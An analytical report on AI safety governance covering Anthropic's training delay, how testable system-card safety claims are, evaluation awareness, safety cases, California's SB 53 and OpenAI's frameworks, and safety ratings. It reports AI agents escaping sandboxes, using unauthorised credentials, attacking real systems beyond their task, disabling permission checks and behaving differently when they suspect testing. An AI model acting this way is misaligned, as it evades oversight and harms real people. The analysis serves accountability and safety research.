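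The steps may also be a smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than they seem. It had recently sold shares to the public, and they rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed in the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the proposed rules for competitors more than the delay, but they did not seem to think Anthropic had given up much. The halt to general release is a clearer sacrifice, as it was when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and customers can see whether a new model comes out.

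### The process or the person

Amodei's delay would be strong evidence about Anthropic's process if a rule had required it, because a less cautious chief executive would then have had to delay too or break the rule openly. Nobody has described such a rule, so the decision may mostly reflect what Amodei thought in November 2026.

Some made-up figures show how much this matters. Suppose 40 of 100 companies with a cautious chief executive and a strong safety process would delay in Anthropic's position, compared with 30 of 100 companies with an equally cautious chief executive and a weak process. An observer who knew that the chief executive was cautious, and who initially thought the process equally likely to be strong or weak, should be only 57% confident after the delay that it was strong.

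Anthropic could reply that Amodei's judgement is part of the process, because version 3.0 of its policy gives the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy. It could add that moving more than 100 people took more than his opinion. The policy also has some checks on him. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, and since April the trust has been able to ask for outside reviews.

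Those checks matter most when the chief executive wants to go ahead, and in November Amodei wanted to wait. A case where the board stopped him from training or releasing a model would be much better evidence about the process. Kolter's testimony about delays at OpenAI is vague, but it at least describes a committee asking executives to wait.

Amodei's recent conduct is probably a better guide than a written commitment to what Anthropic will do next month, while he is in charge and a delay sets the company back only weeks. A written commitment matters more if the company changes leaders or if a delay would lose it the lead. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because it expected that a delay could lose it the lead, so good conduct when a delay means losing only weeks does not replace that promise.

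Anthropic could connect the two by publishing the "higher standard" that its next model has to meet before training begins. Amodei has named better security and alignment as the goals, but outsiders also need to know what result would have delayed training beyond January. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators embedded in the company, and they could report whether anyone checked the result before training started.

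## Whether safety claims in system cards can be tested

System cards often leave out what result would have changed the decision, as Anthropic did when it announced its delay. A card may report hundreds of scores and then call a risk "low", but even a reader who believes every score can't tell whether a worse one would have led to a different conclusion.

### Six parts of a testable claim

A safety claim is testable if evidence could show that it is wrong. It has to specify the model version, the harm, the conditions and the threshold. It also has to include the evidence and specify what result would have changed the developer's decision.

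Developers sometimes offer the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but only Fable has the strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that make it suitable for all users. A claim about refusals could therefore be true of Fable and false of Mythos. Testers may also work with an unfinished version. METR (2026) based its findings for the Mythos 5.2 system card on an early snapshot, which it had assessed by September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release.

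The conditions include every way people can access the model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its biological-weapons filters for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web reported the scale in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A statement that these filters protect a model could have been true for the public without being true for the contractors.

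Before it runs a test, a developer should write down what result would change its decision, because staff could explain away a bad score once they have seen it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as having "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The table gives a version of this claim that a test could disprove. Apart from the model and its release date, the details in the table are invented.

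| Part | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Sonnet 5, as released on June 30, 2026, with its standard safeguards |
| Harm | The model uses passwords or files that it has no permission to use. |
| Conditions | It is working unattended as a coding agent, on tasks sampled from customers' real work. |
| Threshold | This happens in fewer than one task in 1,000. |
| Evidence | Staff ran 5,000 such tasks, and outside reviewers who read the logs found one case. |
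| Result that would have changed the decision | If the reviewers had found two or more cases, Anthropic would have released the model without the ability to run code unattended. |

The last row follows from the threshold. One case is the most that can occur in 5,000 tasks for us to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below one in 1,000.

The new claim is also much narrower than the old one. "Alignment risk" covers anything harmful that a model might do against its developer's wishes, and unauthorised use of a password is only one example. Anthropic would need several claims like this and an argument that together they cover the risk.

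### Passages from three developers

The next table shows which parts appear in six published passages. Five come from the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. The other is an older Google DeepMind passage about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI developers' safety practices, discusses in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Each row covers a single passage, so a missing part may appear elsewhere in the card.

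| Passage | Version | Harm | Conditions | Threshold | Evidence | Result that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Sonnet 5 poses "very low" alignment risk. | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic: there is "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 scores 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where anything above 0.80 is notable. | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
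| OpenAI: Astra scores 55.78% on troubleshooting virology experiments, where the cutoff is 31%. | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| OpenAI: Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of trick prompts about cyberattacks. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro does not yet reliably get people past the main obstacles to making a weapon. | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |

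OpenAI's virology score comes closest to a complete claim, because a model that reaches the High level must have certain safeguards before release. It gets only "partly" in the last column because OpenAI weighs that test alongside three others. Anthropic's virology scores also have a clear threshold, but Anthropic took some of its biology scores from an earlier version without the usual safety training. Anthropic was also already treating its models as able to help make known weapons, so a score of 0.79 would probably not have changed anything.

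The Mythos 5.1 card also shows how a developer can discount a result that reaches a threshold. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of the model without safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed to have become too easy. Both doubts are reasonable, but Anthropic would presumably have found a low score reassuring, and a test read this way can only count in a model's favor. OpenAI had a similar doubt about two of Astra's biology tests but still treated the model as High.

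Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. In one exercise, no team using a Claude model has scored above 3 out of 10 for the feasibility of its plan. But he asks what score would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic addressed this kind of question in its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which has a section on observations that could change the assessment. A similar section in every system card, with numbers, would fill most of the table's last column.

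### A "low" rating and a 3.1% rate

Anthropic rated Mythos 5.2's risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", which is vague. It also published a measurable result about a related danger, from testing the model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that staff had deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, stresses the same improvement.

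The measured rate is a much better claim, because someone else could build a similar sandbox and get a different result. The drop from 39% is too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size, but the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% could easily be chance, since it would be two cases in 1,000 scenarios.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 card, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. In August it raised the rating to "low" after several incidents in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and made the change to reflect its uncertainty. The model that broke out in 3.1% of scenarios therefore has a worse rating now than the model that broke out in 39% had in June.

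The measurement and the rating can be consistent. A model that breaks rules less often might do more damage when it does, and Anthropic's staff may have become less sure of their own reasoning. Few sandbox breaches would lead to a catastrophe. But readers don't know how far the 3.1% would have to rise before the rating changed, so they cannot use the measurement to test the rating.

### What a clean result proves

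System cards often report that testers found nothing. For the public version of Mythos 5.1 and for Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that it has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets a user past the safeguards with very serious consequences. How reassuring this is depends on how hard testers looked.

Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of getting 300 clean trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For other numbers of clean trials, dividing three by the number gives the approximate upper limit at the same confidence. If people use the model a million times, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 failures. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but 300 trials are too few to rule out 10,000. To show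 that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials.

Trials are often less independent than they look. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, describes an automated audit with 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. If some behaviour never appeared in 2,300 independent sessions, its rate could still be as high as 0.13%. But if the model always did the same thing in every repeat of a scenario, the audit would contain only about 1,150 independent trials, and that upper limit would double to 0.26%.

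The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, 300 apparently clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. If they can't notice any, the trials provide no evidence about the failure rate, which is the extreme case of probative blindness.

A search of this kind missed an incident at Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed three in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Those transcripts turned up in August while staff were collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

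Finding the known incidents again is a useful check on the second scan, but four incidents are a small sample. A scan that caught only half of all such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time.

### When a model suspects a test

If a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, even thousands of clean trials are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. In research behind its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports a similar warning from OpenAI about its own models.

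At a 96% rate, the model would have been unsuspecting in only 12 of the 300 clean trials, and 12 clean trials can't rule out a failure rate as high as about 22%. The 1% limit still holds if suspicion makes no difference to the model's behaviour, but if it makes a large difference, 22% is the better limit for use in which the model has no such suspicion.

The institute's finding does not show which of these is right. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning may mention the possibility of a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to answering the question. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal state, and an automated judge scored how far a sense of being tested had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored high enough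 to connect that sense to a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Anthropic could start by publishing separate failure rates for runs with and without signs that the model is suspicious. The comparison would be imperfect, because strange scenarios may cause both suspicion and strange behaviour, but a large difference would be a clear warning.

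When a model suspects that it is being tested, its good results are weakened as evidence more than its bad ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the test in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real.

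Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The same doubt applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1%. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

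### Whether the evidence supports the conclusion

Stein-Perlman reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025 and concluded that the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims. The models often did well on tests of dangerous abilities, and the companies usually did not explain why such scores were compatible with safety. He also thought the companies were not drawing out their models' full abilities and shared too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered. Developers have since filled some of these gaps. For example, the Mythos 5.1 card describes specific weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of new ideas, that Anthropic thinks prevent the model from replacing a leading weapons expert.

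*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by a group including McCaslin and Alaga, proposed a remedy the same year. It is a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, developed with advice from 23 experts. It covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result informed a decision, and it includes a three-page template. A developer could complete the template and still draw a bad conclusion, but readers would have the information needed to point this out.

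METR went further in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined the argument in part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The conclusion might still have been right. METR could find these faults only because Anthropic had published its reasoning.

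A numerical threshold can also make a disagreement clearer. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the speed of the company's AI progress. Its cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 say this has not happened. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz therefore objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The estimate does not settle the matter, because 1.9 is below a doubling and 3 is above it. A threshold therefore needs a rule for uncertain measurements, such as whether the best estimate or the top of the range counts, so that the developer cannot choose after seeing the figures.

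Outside reviewers also depend on the developer's cooperation. METR drafted its summary for the Mythos 5.2 card, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released that model without the institute's tests, the first time it had bypassed them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz) notes that it had not.

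### How a safety case exposes a claim to challenge

Even precise claims show that a system is safe only if someone explains how they fit together, which a safety case is meant to do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope within which the case holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against release. The case also has to address outcomes, so a developer that shows it followed its own framework still has to show why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

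In one illustrative safety case, the objective is a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Confirming this by observation alone would take about 30 million years without such an event, so the developer has to break the objective into smaller claims that can be tested, such as that the model cannot complete a particular step of an attack. The case expires once better tools or further training have improved the model by more than a stated margin, and the developer must then write a new one. An independent reviewer looks for weak steps in the argument before the case goes to the decision-maker.

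Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has some of this structure. It bases its misalignment rating on eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or abilities to act without being noticed. Two weeks later, the Mythos 5.1 card described that model as among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Because the report lists its claims, a reader could see that this finding bore on the first one and check Anthropic's reasons for leaving the rating unchanged.

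The structure is less helpful when every step is rated only in words. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, breaks Anthropic's argument into probabilities that multiply together, with levels such as "low" and "somewhat low". The product of three "low" factors is one in 1,000 if "low" means 10%, but one in a million if it means 1%. Two readers could therefore accept every step and still disagree about the risk by a factor of 1,000.

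Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the method behind it. In established industries, engineers start the case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly focus on the decision to release a finished model, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft, by comparison, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests. Feakins, Habli and Morgan warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made, as happened with the Nimrod safety case.

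The criticism fits the Hugging Face break-in well, because the break-in happened before any release decision. OpenAI's later guidelines do cover training. But the comparison with aircraft is imperfect, because engineers know a good deal about why a wing holds, while AI developers often cannot predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. They have to rely more on tests of the finished model, whatever they write down earlier. Starting early would still help with choices whose effects are clearer, such as whether to connect the test environment to the internet.

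Feakins and colleagues also criticise a proposal that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. They note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These are weak reasons not to use both. A developer's staff have a strong incentive to find the safety case convincing, and someone whose job is to argue that the system is dangerous may be the first to ask what result would have stopped the launch.

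### Limits of precise claims

Details about tests, like details about safeguards, can be dangerous to publish. An exact description of a biology test might teach someone a step in making a weapon. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having the ability being tested. Anthropic redacted some text from its *2025 pilot risk report* for fear of misuse and some to protect commercial secrets, but it showed all the redacted text to METR and an internal review team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. A developer can usually keep the prompts private and still publish the threshold and the number of trials and failures.

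A precise claim can also concern something trivial. A developer could promise that its model will refuse 99.9% of requests that contain the word "bomb", test this thoroughly and pass, even if the model helps anyone who makes the same request without that word. A small percentage can also make a serious problem look minor. The Mythos 5.1 card reports that the model worked around safety controls, or launched helpers with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That could still mean almost 100 cases per million completions. Whether they matter depends on what the model did in each case.

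Developers may also neglect dangers that are hard to measure if outsiders reward only numbers. *Section 2*, a summary of another part of the Mythos Preview card, notes that Anthropic's 2026 policy relies less on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall judgement. This makes its conclusions harder to test, but it lets staff consider risks that have no good test. For instance, the August risk report admits that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. That admission gives readers a better reason to doubt the clean test results than most of the exact scores do, even though it includes no threshold or number.

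## What changed when safety frameworks became a legal duty

Until 2026, a developer that published a false safety claim risked little more than criticism. California can now fine it, and other governments have passed similar laws. These laws give developers a reason to keep their safety promises, but also to make fewer or weaker ones.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they do. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer can be fined for breaking its own rules, but not because those rules are poor. According to a press release from the California Senate, the bill created no new liability for harm caused by AI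 systems.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act uses the same revenue threshold, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

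The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and OpenAI signed it in summer 2025, according to CIO Dive. The Next Web reported that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

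### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026 for the Californian and European rules. It overlaps with the company's older Preparedness Framework, but the two differ on some of the most demanding commitments.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping development | OpenAI halts development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. | OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk is too high. There is no explicit rule on halting development. |
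| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with" outside testers if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" outside input. |
| Safety Advisory Group | The group approves the accounts of how harm could occur, reviews whether a model has crossed a threshold, and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Leadership makes the final decision. | The group's recommendations inform OpenAI's written reasons for accepting a risk. For more detail, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the older framework. |
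| Models used only inside OpenAI | The rules cover internal agents that are a substantial advance, and Critical models during development. | The rules cover released models and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get round oversight. |

The clearest difference is on halting development. OpenAI copied its definition of a Critical cyber model into the new document almost word for word, as "Tier 3", and did the same in biology, but it left out the instruction to halt development that accompanies both definitions in the older framework. OpenAI writes that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development", so a lawyer could argue that a model with unacceptable risk may not be. That argument would be much harder to enforce than an explicit instruction to halt.

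OpenAI decides under either framework whether a release needs outside testers, so the two differ less on outside testing than they seem to. But the older one requires OpenAI to use outside testers once it decides they are needed and finds suitable ones. The EU's code is stricter than both because it calls for independent evaluations unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

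The advisory group reviews changes to the older framework, while OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the new one. Legal oversight is natural for a compliance document, but lawyers may care more about whether a clause is legally adequate than whether it prevents an accident.

The clause on internal models matters because the Hugging Face break-in mainly involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk from models that circumvent oversight. OpenAI's framework covers internal models in roughly that case only. It would probably cover the break-in, since the agents escaped their test environment, but it might not cover an employee using an unreleased model to plan an attack.

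The legal document is stronger in some respects. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the older framework's definition of severe harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the older framework, though OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. OpenAI also commits to recording why it accepted a model's risk and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. System cards usually lack this. OpenAI does not promise to publish these records, but an investigator could demand them.

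### Which framework counts

Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down version" of the old document. It doubts the company's commitment to anything that appears only in the old one, because OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 for breaking the new one.

When OpenAI announced the new document, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Its later conduct gives this claim some support. In August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, which no explicit rule in the legal document required. In September, it used the Preparedness Framework's threshold when it designated Astra as Critical.

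Both readings can be right, because the older framework can guide OpenAI's staff while the newer one limits what California can punish. The critics mostly worry that a less cautious chief executive could later drop the halt rule without changing the document that California enforces.

The older framework still matters legally, because SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI could be liable if it claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework and did not. In Europe, the new document serves only as a public summary of a fuller framework, which may be stricter. If OpenAI keeps the halt rule when it revises the older framework, and copies the rule into the legal document, the critics' best example will no longer hold.

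### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, OpenAI was accused of violating it. The company had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats it as the company's first model at the High level in cybersecurity. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, and OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached that level.

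For a model rated High for cyber capability, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers, and safeguards against a misaligned model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released such a model without the misalignment safeguards.

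OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model had high cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, though OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that he did not find the documents ambiguous.

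The OpenAI framework does use the words "in conjunction with", but in the column that describes the risk. The column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition, so the critics' reading is more natural. However, that column requires the safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", not for release to customers. Whether OpenAI broke the rule may therefore depend on how widely its staff were using the model, which outsiders could not see.

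California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no public finding on the complaint by early December. The same complaint would be harder to make about a new model today, because the Frontier Governance Framework has no matching rule on misalignment safeguards.

### Why sociologists expect paper compliance

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because society expects them. An organisation without the expected department or procedure loses support even if it does its work well. If the structure interferes with the work, managers keep it for outsiders to see and let staff work as before. AI developers gain from having the expected documents. An analyst told CIO Dive that large companies already favour suppliers that can demonstrate disciplined testing.

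At OpenAI, such a separation would show up as release decisions made without consulting the framework, or as controls that engineers never built. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that its models run "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that their outgoing connections are limited. It published this two days after its agents first gained unauthorised internet access. The statement may still have been true, since a control can exist and fail. Records of how engineers set up the test environment would help settle whether it was.

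Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, described a different gap, in which an organisation follows its policy faithfully but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. They expected this to spread as outsiders checked compliance more closely, because close checking makes organisations carry out rules whether or not the rules work. OpenAI could file every incident report on time and still have as many incidents as before. Evidence of this gap would be that compliance was good but the rate of escapes from test environments did not change, provided monitoring was equally thorough throughout.

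*Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (Edelman, 1992) studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that were vague about what compliance required. Employers set up anti-discrimination offices and wrote policies, which signalled compliance while leaving managers a good deal of freedom. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) found that federal judges increasingly accepted these kinds of offices and policies as evidence of fair treatment without asking how well they worked.

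The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute resembles the first part of this story. OpenAI wrote the rule, called it ambiguous, and gave its own interpretation in the system card released with the model. The second part would follow if a regulator or judge treated the advisory group's approval as proof of compliance without asking what the group had examined.

Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls because the work itself is too hard to inspect. Organisations then produce records that auditors can check, and everyone is reassured. The Moura coal mine passed audits of this kind before its disaster. Illinois's audits could have the same weakness if the auditors report only missing documents and late signatures. Auditors would do better to pick a few security alerts at random and find out who read each one, what they did, and whether they could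 have stopped the run.

None of this requires bad faith, and a structure created for show can become useful later. For example, a compliance officer OpenAI hires to satisfy California law may end up insisting that a test be stopped.

### The case for legal duties

A legal duty makes false statements riskier for developers. SB 53 exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so it does not punish honest mistakes. But an executive who knows that a monitor is switched off now has a better reason not to sign a statement that it is running.

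How much better depends on the size of the fine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a safeguard lets a developer launch a week earlier, which is worth $50 million, and that regulators have a 10% chance of finding out. A $1 million fine would cost the developer $100,000 on average, far less than it gains. For a developer with a turnover of $30 billion, the largest European fine would be $900 million, or $90 million on average, which is more than the $50 million gain. A company publicly found to have lied about safety could also lose customers and staff, so even California's fines may have some effect.

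Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) supported the bill with arguments from a report the state commissioned. Seeing a developer's safety case clarifies how the company justifies its decisions, and mandatory incident reports add evidence about what goes wrong. The report also recommended stronger protection for whistleblowers. That could help at OpenAI, where three dismissed safety researchers say former colleagues have become afraid to speak. But SB 53's main protections cover employees whose job includes assessing or managing safety risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company may have less protection.

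California's law also gives the state information that the public does not get. Large developers must confidentially send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries, the incident reports and the whistleblowers' reports are exempt from public records requests. Secrecy may make developers more candid, but it leaves outsiders relying on officials to read the material and act on it.

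Verification is the weakest part of SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Illinois's auditors should be able to fill part of this gap if they can read internal records, such as OpenAI's full safeguards reports, and interview the people who wrote them.

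Audits would not stop developers from writing their own rules. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. A promise to halt development is much easier to break than a promise to take "appropriate" measures, so unless the law sets a minimum, the more careful developer takes on more legal risk. The EU's code sets more of a minimum than California's law does.

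### Enforcement so far

California has gone furthest. Its attorney general's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

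California sued OpenAI in mid-November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the attorney general's office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also calls the company a public nuisance. Public nuisance is a much older legal idea than SB 53, and a court could order changes on that ground without deciding whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework. The case may still bring out internal records that show how staff used the framework. But California also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of every incident, so a legal right to records does not guarantee getting them quickly.

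The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4. Both companies have disclosed break-ins by their agents during testing. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could fine a developer over a model it has released, but not over an agent that escapes during an experiment before release.

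## External ratings of AI developers' safety

Nonprofits, universities and testing companies publish ratings to help the public compare AI developers' safety rules and conduct. Laws such as California's SB 53 let a state punish a developer for breaking its own safety rules, but they don't provide this comparison. A grade is much quicker to read than a system card, so journalists and customers may rely on it heavily. But most of these ratings are based on what developers publish, so a company might get a better grade just by improving its paperwork.

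### How the AI Safety Index works

One of the broadest ratings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 from companies' documents, press reports, results on public benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and answers to a survey. They arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering the domains closest to their expertise.

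Each expert reads the evidence for a whole domain, decides what matters most and gives the company a letter grade, without scoring the indicators individually. The institute converts the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C and 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. It then averages the six domain scores, so each counts for a sixth of the final score. The table shows the overall results and three of the domains.

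| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
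| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
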